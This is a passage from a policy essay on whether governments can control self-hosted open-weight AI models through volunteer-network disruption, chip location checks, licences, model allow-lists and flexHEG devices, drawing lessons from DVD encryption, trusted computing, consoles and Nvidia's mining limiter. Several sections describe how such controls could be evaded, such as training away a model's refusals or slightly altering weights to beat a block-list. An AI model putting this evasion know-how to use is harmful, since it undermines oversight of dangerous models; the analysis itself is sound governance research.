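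The American record industry also took legal action against more than 30,000 people between 2003 and 2008, then largely stopped. File sharing continued, and convenient legal streaming later drew away many users the lawsuits had not deterred.

Volunteer inference should be easier to disrupt than file sharing. A downloader can collect a film piece by piece over a week, but a chain for Kimi needs 47 machines online at the same moment. If each machine is online 90% of the time, all 47 are online together less than 1% of the time. With three machines for every part, at least one machine for each part is online 95% of the time if they fail independently, but the network then needs 141 cards. However, most people who shared music were breaking the law, whereas hosting part of a lawful open model is not an offence, so authorities would need a new law or evidence of a particular crime to act against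 most hosts.

### Why an offender would usually rent a server

Renting is faster, more reliable and more private than using a volunteer network. Chen and colleagues price a rented gaming card at $0.56 an hour, so 18 of them, enough for Ergo, would cost about $10 an hour. An eight-chip server costs more but avoids the internet delay between cards. The cloud company would have a record of the account, perhaps under a false name, but it would not normally read the prompts, whereas the strangers in a volunteer network could try to.

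Fraud, harassment and abusive images need only a small model on one card, so a network adds little. Someone who wants advice on a weapon may want the strongest model available, but has the most to lose if a stranger reads the question. That person could instead run Ergo from a disk at home, where a long answer takes nearly eight hours. A volunteer network might cut the wait to an hour or two, but that seems too small a benefit to justify the loss of secrecy.

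Strict identity checks on cloud customers would make volunteer networks somewhat more attractive, mainly to people who cannot pay or cannot get a false identity. A private stack of Macs like Geerling's is a more serious gap for governance than Petals, because a group with money could buy one, no stranger can observe it, and it has none of the high-bandwidth memory that Rahman's proposed register would count.

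## Can a chip be made to refuse a model?

Engineers could build a chip that runs only the models an authority has approved, but nobody sells a graphics card that works this way. Supporters of compute governance like the idea because it would work inside the user's own machine, where cloud companies can't close an account or model hubs delete a file. The hard part is telling a model apart from other software that uses the same arithmetic.

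Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions that report on or restrict how people use a chip. Designers can build them into the chip, its enclosure or its firmware (the manufacturer's software that controls the chip).

### From location checks to licences

The mildest mechanism reports where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

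greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. Location checks could help find smuggled chips at low cost, but they reveal nothing about the model a chip is running, and a chip running a downloaded model in someone's home is usually where the seller would expect it to be.

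A meter counts a chip's operations and can slow or stop the chip at a limit. It could pick out a long training run, but it would have trouble distinguishing a small model from a game. A game that keeps a gaming card working at 30 trillion operations a second, well below the peak of a top card, would use about 4.3 × 10^17 operations in four hours. The home card in our earlier example needs two and a half minutes and 6 × 10^14 operations to write a long answer. In the same four hours, it could write 96 such answers using less than a seventh as many operations as the game.

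Any limit low enough to restrict the model would therefore stop the game first. The meter could be set to count only the work of the card's specialised AI circuits, but many games also use those circuits to sharpen their images. Ansari cites a similar warning that limits tight enough to block small AI systems would disrupt a lot of innocent academic and business work.

Slowing a chip also affects training much more than inference. In one scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal computing performance. The 20,000 H100 chips that could reach the EU's threshold in twelve days would then take more than three years. But a single H100 could still do the arithmetic for our long answer in about two minutes, provided its memory kept working at normal speed.

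An operating licence is a permission that expires. In 2024 James Petrie, a researcher on chip security, proposed adding licences to existing data-centre chips through a firmware update. Ansari describes a later design by Petrie that builds licensing into the circuits. The chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority returns a signed licence for a certain amount of computation. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip checks the signature, and each job then uses up part of the allowance. When the allowance runs out, small security blocks disable essential circuits until the authority issues a new licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

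Licences would give an authority something like a hosted provider's power to ban a user. If police learned that someone was using a private model for fraud, the authority could refuse to renew the licence for that person's chip. But the licence wouldn't help police discover the fraud, because it depends on who owns the chip, not on what the chip runs.

A stricter system would require a signed permission for each job. This might be practical for large training runs, which are few and planned well ahead, but it makes little sense for inference. The coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' study called their models about nine times per request. Anyone deciding whether to allow a call would also have to read the prompt, which would leave the user with no more privacy than a hosted service provides.

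Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, and those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | Ansari's rating | Effect on a downloaded model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Where a chip may be | Near-term in software; a strongly tamper-resistant version requires R&D | None |
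| Metering and throttling | How much a chip computes | Requires R&D | Very little |
| Operating licence | Whose chip works | Requires R&D | Could disable a known offender's chip |
| Approval of each job | Which jobs run | Speculative, for training runs that several parties must approve | Impractical |
| Allow-list | Which models run | Not rated separately | Could block unapproved and altered models |

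Most of the mechanisms on Ansari's list were designed with training in mind. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari found a direct or near-direct hardware counterpart for only twelve of the twenty controls on inference.

### How an allow-list would work

An allow-list could use the same kind of signature as an operating licence, but the signature would apply to a particular model.

1. A developer submits a model to an authority. The authority tests it and computes a fingerprint, a short number that a mathematical function derives from all the weights.
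2. The authority signs the fingerprint with a private key, which it keeps on a guarded machine of its own.
3. The manufacturer builds the matching public key into every chip. This key can check signatures but cannot create them, so nobody could forge an approval by reading it.
4. When a user loads the model, the chip computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches the signed one.
5. If it does, the chip runs the model and prevents other software from changing the weights in memory. If not, the chip refuses to run it.

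At ten gigabytes a second, the check would take about two seconds for the small Qwen model and two and a half minutes for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, and no other measure can fix this weakness after release. Under this design, the chip would reject the altered weights because their fingerprint would be different. A user might still trick the approved model with a clever prompt, but its safeguards would last much longer than they do now.

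Harmless changes would be blocked too. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own terminology would need a new signature, and so would a hobbyist who compressed one to fit on a graphics card with less memory. Reviewing each of Hugging Face's two million models for one hour would take 1,000 reviewers a year. The authority could instead automatically approve changes that used less than some amount of training, but removing refusals takes so little training that those changes would be approved too.

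Updates create another problem, because when a developer fixes a dangerous flaw and gets the new version signed, the old version's signature is still valid. To reject the old version, the chip would need to download a list of withdrawn approvals, which it could not do if its owner kept it offline. Signatures that expire would solve this, but every user would then have to renew approval for models that had not changed. The authority would also have to guard its private key carefully, because anyone who stole it could approve any model.

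The most serious difficulty is getting the chip to recognise that it is loading a model, which it must do before any of these steps. A graphics card receives tables of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. Physics simulations, photo editors and games send it similar tables, and nothing in the arithmetic marks a table as the weights of a language model. The chip could rely on programs to declare when they are loading a model, but a user could then choose a program that doesn't.

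The alternative is for the chip to refuse all heavy matrix multiplication without a signature. The signing authority would then have to approve scientific software, new games and students' programming exercises as well as models. Earlier attempts to lock personal computers to approved software suggest that many owners would object. Whoever controlled the signatures could also abuse that power.

An allow-list for graphics cards would not cover every computer that can run a model. An ordinary desktop computer without a graphics card can read perhaps 80 gigabytes a second from its main memory. In theory, that is enough for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B to generate about 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. To close this gap, a government would have to extend the restriction to every general-purpose processor.

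### Why a block-list would be weaker

A block-list sounds less intrusive, since the chip would run everything except certain banned models, but it would be easy to evade. The chip would refuse any file whose fingerprint matched one on a list sent out by the authority. Fingerprint functions are designed so that the smallest change to a file gives a completely different fingerprint. If someone slightly altered one of Qwen's 35 billion weights, the file would no longer match the list, and the model's answers would be practically the same.

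People also change these files for innocent reasons. A popular open model circulates in many compressed versions, each with its own fingerprint. The authority would have to find and list all of them, and any user could create a new one in seconds.

A looser comparison that measured the similarity between two sets of weights might catch many altered copies. However, each chip would need reference data for every banned model, and the comparison might block harmless models that other developers had built from the same original. Monitoring the chip's behaviour would not help, since a model performs the same arithmetic operations after its refusals are removed.

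A block-list lets through anything the authority has not yet seen, including every newly altered copy of a blocked model. An allow-list stops those copies, but it also stops all harmless software that the authority doesn't recognize.

### A second processor to check the first

The best-known proposal for a programmable system of this kind is the flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. A flexHEG would consist of an AI chip, its memory and a smaller "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check them against a set of rules.

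The guarantee processor could issue attestations about what the chip had done, such as confirming that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. It could also enforce rules directly, for example by blocking the chip unless its owner installed new firmware every three months. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

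Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it, checks that its firmware is genuine and can produce attestations. But Ansari notes that Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other, and they do not protect the chip's operation from someone with physical access to it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a flexHEG is feasible, although they expect early versions may have to compromise on security and the sophistication of their rules.

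FlexHEGs could allow private inference without making the weights public. A developer could encrypt a model so that only approved devices could decrypt it, and the guarantee processor would run it only with its safeguards on. The customer could keep prompts private, and the developer would know that nobody could copy the weights or train away the refusals. This could appeal to companies and governments that want to keep their data in-house, as a compromise between a hosted service and an open-weight model. It would not restrict Kimi and other models whose unencrypted weights are already public.

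FlexHEGs could also help on rented servers, where a law could require an attestation that the customer's model is approved. The company would learn the model's identity without reading the prompts. Customers with unusual or heavily modified models would face the same delays as under any allow-list.

Tampering is a bigger problem with privately owned devices. Ansari argues that protection does not need to be perfect, because companies will comply if evasion costs more than compliance, and states may hesitate to tamper if inspectors could later find signs of it. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. But a self-hoster may need to defeat only one, and nobody is going to inspect millions of homes. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on how people use a model, and that extracting a protected model might take only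 one.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring a much more modest measure. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would have made companies such as Nvidia build location verification into AI chips before exporting them.

A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to reliably reveal whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the customer's premises would count. Rehman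 objects that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows when they are coming can hide smuggled chips. This seems right, and the quoted text would not stop the department from inspecting at random.

The bill applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not affect someone who buys a card in the United States and uses it there. The 2025 version defined the covered chips by their export classification, which since October 2023 has included a few of the fastest gaming cards. An RTX 5090 sold abroad might therefore need a security mechanism, unless the final text defines the chips differently. Even then, the mechanism would check the card's location and would not restrict which models it could run.

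The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

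Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that a year later Nvidia made the tool compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool verifies each product's identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. This is good evidence that tracking works in data centres whose operators cooperate, but it does not prove that tracking would work against an owner trying to hide a chip.

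The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a July move to add it and two other export-control measures. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it.

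Foster wants to go further. Reuters reported in 2025 that he originally planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced graphics processor. The system would check the licence before the chip could connect. The bill could affect some self-hosters if it covered chips inside the United States, but the licence would not distinguish one model from another.

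### How long would existing chips stay useful?

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the controls would need another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If a law in January 2027 required every new AI chip and gaming card to contain a mechanism that could refuse a model, then on that estimate manufacturers would keep selling uncontrolled cards until some time between mid-2028 and early 2031, and people who disliked the law could buy them in the meantime.

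Graphics cards last a long time. Nvidia issued regular driver updates for its 2016 generation of gaming cards until October 2025. The RTX 3090, which went on sale in 2020, has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the compressed weights of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a model that Alibaba released more than five years later. If cards stay useful for eight to ten years, the last uncontrolled ones would stop being useful between 2036 and 2041, roughly 10 to 14 years after the law passed.

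Some would last even longer. If owners discarded a fifth of the uncontrolled cards each year, the number left after *t* years would be

cards remaining = original number × 0.8^*t*.

Of every ten million cards, about a million would still be in use after ten years. The law would have made them rarer and probably more expensive, but people could still find them second-hand.

Old cards can also become more capable as developers fit better models into the same memory. A person who already owned an RTX 3090 could download a model that scores almost as well as OpenAI's o3, which was one of the best models in April 2025. The old card will fall further behind the newest hardware, but it will still be able to run any model it can run today.

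Data-centre chips would be easier to bring under control. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records and existing government registers, which they think could achieve very high coverage because relatively few companies own most of these chips. They hope owners could return some older chips for retrofitting. The census would probably miss many small owners and second-hand buyers, including some of the people most likely to run large open models privately.

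### Should gaming cards be exempt?

Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt gaming cards altogether, while taking reasonable steps to make the cards less useful in large clusters and to prevent stockpiling. Major companies and states would have trouble secretly buying enough cards to matter, so the exemption would not undermine an agreement on training the most powerful models.

They accept that malicious people could still use gaming cards for fine-tuning and inference, but they expect flexHEGs to keep the weights of powerful models away from such people. The weights of open-weight models are public, which makes the case for exempting gaming cards much weaker.

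Even if small amounts of computing turn out to be dangerous, Aarne and Petrie doubt that controls on gaming cards would be worthwhile. Recalling the cards people already own would probably be impractical, so restrictions on new ones would not hamper malicious users much. Most of the mechanisms they discuss for preventing malicious use would also be poorly suited to consumer chips. One reason is that a chip has no access to a person's intentions, and a request for the symptoms of a poison needs much the same arithmetic whether it comes from a nurse or a murderer.

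Gomes is more hopeful about controlling hardware. Gomes wants weights to circulate freely while chips provide the safeguards. The proposal starts with three rules for chips that have the necessary security features:

- the chip must keep a signed record of any training run above a set size,
- the most capable models must be tied to particular approved installations so that nobody can copy them, and
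- chips must regularly confirm that they are following the rules, or lose some of their abilities.

The first rule would not affect someone who only runs a model. The second works for encrypted models but not for published weights, since nobody can tie a public file to one installation. The third could affect a self-hoster with a new chip, but Gomes writes that the initial rules would not restrict how people deploy models. The rules would therefore make large-scale computing easier to supervise, but they would not stop any chip from running Kimi.

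Gomes addresses the problem of older chips by comparing them to products containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol allowed a transition of several years while new products met stricter standards, and Gomes argues that new chips could gradually replace uncontrolled ones in the same way. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all the growth came from controlled chips, uncontrolled chips would provide only about 3% of the total after five years, even if they all still worked.

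This is a good answer if the danger depends on the total amount of uncontrolled computing, as it does for secretly training a frontier model. The damage from CFCs likewise depended on how much gas people released. But the harm from one person running a dangerous model does not shrink when other people buy controlled chips. Gomes' approach could work well for companies, ministries and hospitals that want to prove they are using approved systems, and that might accept controlled chips in return for easier access to advanced hardware. Aarne and Petrie conclude that governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies to deal with malicious use on small amounts of private hardware, whether or not they restricted new gaming cards.

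## What do copy protection and trusted computing teach about controlling personal computers?

For decades, companies have tried to stop people from doing certain things with their own computers, especially copying. Their locks have lasted longest on closed devices such as game consoles, where one company designs the hardware, approves the software and runs the online service. Locks on ordinary personal computers, which people use to self-host models, have mostly failed within a few years or never caught on.

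### DVD encryption

Film studios hesitated to sell films in digital form because anyone could make a perfect copy. In 1996, electronics and computer companies developed an encryption system for the studios. According to *Universal v. Corley* (2001), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, the studios licensed the decryption keys to makers of DVD players, who had to keep the keys secret. A licensed player would show a film but not let the viewer save it.

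DVDs went on sale in 1997. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two online acquaintances studied a licensed player and wrote a program to decrypt the discs. Johansen seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. Hundreds of websites soon offered the program, and some refused the studios' demands to remove it. The copy protection was fragile because every player had to contain the means of decrypting films, and the studios could not change the discs and players that people already owned.

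Congress had tried to strengthen such locks in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids bypassing a lock on a copyrighted work or supplying tools made mainly for that purpose. The studios used it to sue Eric Corley, who had published Johansen's program on a hacker magazine's website. They won despite a free-speech challenge, but the judgment had no effect on copies of the program elsewhere. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003.

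The ban also affected researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* says that Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated a lock on digital music, faced a threat of liability for presenting the findings. A ban on tampering with AI chips could likewise deter people who look for flaws to fix.

Section 1201 generally does not require manufacturers to build locks, and it states that makers of computers and electronics need not design their products to respond to any particular lock. Congress made an exception for new VHS recorders, which from April 2000 had to respond to a signal on protected tapes that spoiled any recording of them. This is an unusually close precedent for a law requiring chips to block certain models, but the rule was much easier to write because the signal was standard and a video recorder does only one job.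 Even so, Congress exempted second-hand recorders.

### Trusted computing

Around 2000, a group of large computer companies began planning a personal computer that could prove what software it was running. *Trusted Computing* (2003), by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), distinguishes two main projects. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) wrote hardware specifications, and Microsoft worked on changes to Windows, called Palladium and later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base.

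*'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) describes a small chip that would compute a fingerprint of a computer's hardware and software at startup. If the fingerprint matched an approved state, the chip would release the keys to protected files and programs. It could also confirm the match to an outside company, so that Disney, for example, could send a film only to machines running an approved player. The owner could still run other software, but that software could not open anything protected.

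Microsoft promoted Palladium as a defence against viruses and other attacks, and film and music companies hoped it would prevent copying. In May 2004 CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft was dropping the project because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for it. The product manager who had given CRN that explanation then told reporters that the project was "alive and kicking", according to eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004). But Microsoft never released the full system. IT World Canada reported that by 2005 Microsoft was presenting a much smaller feature, which protects the data on a lost laptop, as the plan's "first manifestation".

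The chip survived as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which Windows 11 requires. Hackaday's *Forced E-Waste PCs and the Case of Windows 11's Trusted Platform* (2025) explains that Windows uses it to check that nobody has altered the start-up software and to store disk encryption keys. Other programs rarely use it, partly because it is hard to program, according to Korchagin's conference talk *TPMs and the Linux Kernel* (2025). Most of what lasted from the plan protects a computer's owner from thieves and intruders, and a TPM does not stop anyone from running an AI model.

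Garrett (2025), in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*, explains that streaming services often reserve their sharpest video for devices with hardware protection. On a Windows computer, the graphics processor decrypts the film in memory that the operating system cannot read, which is why a screenshot shows only a black window. Graphics cards already do for films roughly what some researchers want future chips to do for encrypted models. But this protects only films that arrive encrypted. The same card will play an unprotected copy, and an open-weight model is like an unprotected copy that the studio itself gave away.

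### Consoles and phones

Console makers often sell the machine cheaply and earn money from games, so they want to block pirated copies. The manufacturer signs each approved program with a private key, and the console refuses to run anything without a valid signature. The allow-list for AI models described earlier uses the same method, which has often worked well on consoles. Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and for more than ten years there was no public break that let owners play pirated games. Microsoft also let hobbyists run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave them less reason to try to break the console's protection.

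In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's start-up code, which Nintendo could not change on the millions of consoles it had already sold. Nintendo corrected the flaw in new consoles and banned consoles that had been altered from its online service. Owners of old consoles could still play pirated games, but the risk of losing online play probably kept many from trying.

Installing unapproved apps on Apple's iPhone has become harder over time. Enthusiasts regularly found ways to do it in the phone's early years, and since 2010 American regulators have exempted the practice from the ban in section 1201. Such methods now appear less often for current models. Apple can fix a flaw in a routine update, and its app store meets most people's needs.

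Similar checks have spread to some games on ordinary computers. In *Yes for DRM*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, excors (2025) recalls that the online shooter *Valorant* has for years required many players to use Secure Boot, which checks a computer's start-up software. In a later comment, excors adds that the game uses the TPM mainly to recognise the computers of players it has banned. Reader comments are a weak source, but the explanation makes sense. Players accept the check because they dislike cheats, and the company can enforce it because nobody can play without connecting to its servers. Someone running a downloaded model does not have to connect to any such server.

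### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold graphics cards that detected and slowed one kind of computation. In early 2021, gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted gamers to get the cards and planned to sell miners a separate product. When the RTX 3060, released that February, detected signs of Ethereum mining, it cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) checked one another, so that users could not remove the limit.

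The following month, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lacked the limit. It extended the limit to other new cards in May under the label "Lite Hash Rate", but by August miners had software that recovered about 70% of the cards' full speed. By May 2022, about 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, they could recover all of it. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

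The limiter probably made the cards less attractive to miners for a while. Its task was easier than recognising language models would be for a chip. Every Ethereum miner had to perform the same calculation, because the network would reject any other result, whereas a self-hoster can alter a model or switch to another without anyone else having to accept the result. One company also controlled both the hardware and the official driver. Miners had a strong financial reason to defeat the limiter, which most hobbyists with a language model would lack, but a few skilled people were enough to write the software that all the miners used.

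### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Colour copiers and scanners made counterfeiting easier, so central banks arranged for machines to recognise their notes. Since about 1996, many banknotes have carried a pattern of small circles that some copiers detect. Security researcher Markus Kuhn identified the pattern in 2002 while experimenting with a copier that would not copy a ten-euro note. In 2004 a group of central banks announced another system for image software, and programs such as Photoshop now will not open scans of many banknotes.

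These detectors work because the central bank prints the same marks on every banknote, and a forger who scans a real note scans the marks too. Few people have an honest reason to make a realistic copy, so hardly anyone objects when the detectors block one.

Counterfeit detectors seem to stop casual attempts better than determined ones. In 2014 the US Secret Service attributed nearly 60% of the counterfeit money it had recovered to inkjet and laser printers, compared with less than 1% in 1995. The detectors therefore did not end home counterfeiting, but the figures don't show how many forgeries they prevented, because printers also became much better and cheaper over that period.

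Many colour laser printers also help investigators after a crime by printing tiny yellow dots on each page that record the device and the time of printing. Xerox and Canon developed the method in the 1980s, and the public learned of it only in 2004. The method works because the printer adds the dots without the user's cooperation. With a self-hosted model, however, the user controls the software that would add a comparable mark to the output.

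### Why one unprotected copy is enough

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers explained why copy protection could not keep popular works off file-sharing networks. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share digital files, from websites to discs passed between friends. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some users of any widely distributed work will obtain it in a form they can copy.
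2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people together.

It follows that a lock does not have to fail for everyone. One skilled person can remove it, and everybody else can copy the result. If each of *n* owners has an independent chance *p* of removing the lock, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of ten million owners has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the lock, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995%. This calculation makes the crude assumption that the owners' chances are independent. If the lock were ten times harder to break, the chance would still be 63%.

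For open-weight models, the first assumption holds because the developer publishes a usable copy. The argument then applies to a model's safeguards, since one team can train away the refusals and share the altered weights. It also applies to locks on chips. Biddle and colleagues distinguish locks that are "break once, break everywhere" from those where defeating the lock on one device does not help defeat the next. If a program could defeat a graphics card's lock, every owner could download that program. If each card needed delicate physical work, most owners would give up, though a well-equipped group would need to alter only a few cards.

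Biddle and colleagues also considered a law that would require players to check films for a hidden mark and refuse unlicensed copies. They expected it to fail because people could replace a detector in software, and one in hardware would become useless within days of its release, even though buyers expect hardware to last for years. Buyers would also value a player with a detector less than one without, so manufacturers would not add it unless the law made them. In 2002 Senator Fritz Hollings proposed requiring copy protection in digital devices, including computers, but the bill failed.

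Legal action had worked better against the services that helped people find files. Biddle and colleagues thought that without those services, groups of friends would still share files, but less conveniently. They also expected companies to obey copyright law and police their own networks. A government ban on an open model would probably have similar effects. However, Moody (2026) argues in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* that action against a few large platforms is already becoming less useful for enforcing copyright, because people can now generate material on their own computers.

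### Objections to locked computers

Anderson objected to trusted computing mainly because it would move control of a computer from its owner to whoever wrote the software. Software companies could encrypt a customer's documents so that only their own programs could read them, which would make it very expensive to switch to a competitor. A system for deleting pirated songs could also delete other files. Anderson expected police to use it first, to delete images of child abuse, followed by litigants with court orders and eventually governments that wanted to suppress their critics.

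Anderson thought that by 2008 the consequences of switching off trusted computing might be intolerable. That did not happen on personal computers, whose owners can still install Linux and run almost anything. But some of the abuses he predicted occurred on more tightly controlled devices. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle readers because the seller lacked the rights. In 2017 Apple removed apps for evading internet censorship from its Chinese store to comply with local law. An authority that could withdraw a chip's permission to run a model would have a similar power.

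Anderson also reported a more charitable view from Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham argued that some devices should be protected from tampering by their owners, such as the odometer of a car that the owner wants to sell. This comparison is stronger for dangerous AI models than for films, because the models could do more harm to other people. But an odometer performs one function, and making it tamper-proof doesn't affect the rest of the car.

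Doctorow (2011) builds on this difference in *The Coming War on General Computation*. If legislators ban hands-free phones in cars, a car without one is still a car. But nobody asks for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, because nobody knows how to make one. Doctorow argues that a computer is more like the wheel, because engineers do not know how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones someone dislikes. They can only build one that could run everything and then add software that watches the owner and intervenes. One of his examples is Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld console that disabled itself if it found signs of tampering.

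Doctorow is right about the technical problem, which would also make it hard for a chip to distinguish a language model from a game or a physics simulation. But his prediction that banning particular programs will be wholly ineffective is too strong. The Xbox One blocked pirated games for years by running only what Microsoft had approved, which meant most owners could no longer use it as a general-purpose computer. They could accept this because they could do everything else on another machine. A rule covering all new graphics cards would leave them without that alternative.

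### The conditions for success

Even a lock that eventually fails can be worth having. Biddle and colleagues found that existing locks typically protected their contents for months to years. They also noted that DVDs sold far better than the industry had hoped, although anyone could find a program to copy them. Most buyers did not bother to make copies. Five conditions seem to explain most of the difference between the cases.

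| Case | New, closed hardware | Regular online contact | Few makers | Recognisable target | Users gain from the lock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | Players, but not computers | No | No | Yes | Indirectly, through more films | Failed within three years |
| Palladium | No | For some uses | Yes | Yes | Too little | Microsoft never released it in full |
| Consoles | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many held for years |
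| Mining limiter | New cards only | No | Yes | Yes | Gamers did, miners did not | Failed after about 14 months |
| Banknote detectors | No | No | Fairly few | Yes | Hardly noticeable | Deter casual copying |
| Self-hosted models | No | No | Yes, for graphics cards | No | No | Nobody has tried |

Self-hosted models meet only one condition clearly. Few companies make graphics cards, so a government could set rules for new ones, though not for the old cards and ordinary processors that people already own. A self-hoster can keep the computer offline. Chips could be designed to stop working without regular online contact, but this would also shut out laboratories and hospitals that keep their machines offline for security. Unlike a banknote, whose pattern survives scanning, a model's weights have no mark that survives alteration.

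The last condition would be the easiest to change. Biddle and colleagues contrast their film detector with ordinary copy protection, which lets a player open protected films as well as all unprotected ones. Buyers of such a player can therefore watch more films. A flexHEG that ran encrypted models as well as open ones would appeal to buyers for the same reason, and people might buy it even if no law required it. If the best new models were available only in encrypted form, fewer people would have a reason to run Kimi.

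Such models would still face the darknet problem, in which one unlocked copy can supply everyone else. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested ways to tie a model to approved hardware. A "soft" lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on other machines. A "hard" lock scrambles the weights using a characteristic of the approved device, such as how many clock cycles it takes to do a calculation. They write that none of their methods provides security alone, and they did not try to stop attackers who have the approved hardware. If a developer sold the model to home users, every customer would have that hardware. Film companies have the same difficulty. In 2026, the security project Project Bullrun reported in slides that researchers had captured audio from streams whose hardware protection the industry believed was unbreakable.

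### Where the comparison with films fails

Biddle and colleagues listed what file sharing needs, including devices on which people can use the files. This was easy for films, since any cheap computer could play one. But most people who download Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot run it at a useful speed on their own machines. Cloud companies and sellers of data-centre chips can therefore restrict use of the largest models in a way that film studios never could. They lose this advantage with models that fit on a gaming card, such as Qwen3.5 35B-A3B.

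File size offers less protection. In 2002 most home users had modems that carried at most 56 kilobits a second, so a 4.7-gigabyte DVD would have taken nearly eight days to download. Large files held back film sharing for only a few years, until home connections improved. Kimi is more than 300 times larger than that DVD, but a one-gigabit connection can download it in a few hours.

Film studios could also tolerate much more failure than a government trying to prevent a catastrophe. If 90% of viewers pay for a film and 10% copy it, the studio may still make a large profit. A lock on gaming cards that stopped 90% of the groups seeking help with a biological weapon would be much less reassuring. The most skilled groups would be the most likely to get through, as with a ban on open weights.

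## Is it legitimate to govern what individuals compute?

Even if a lock on home computers worked, a government would need a good reason to impose it, because nearly everyone it restricted would be doing something harmless. People object to such controls mainly on grounds of free speech, privacy, the danger of abuse, and unfairness to people and countries with little computing power of their own. These objections are much stronger against a rule covering every graphics card than against a rule covering cloud companies.

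### Are model weights speech?

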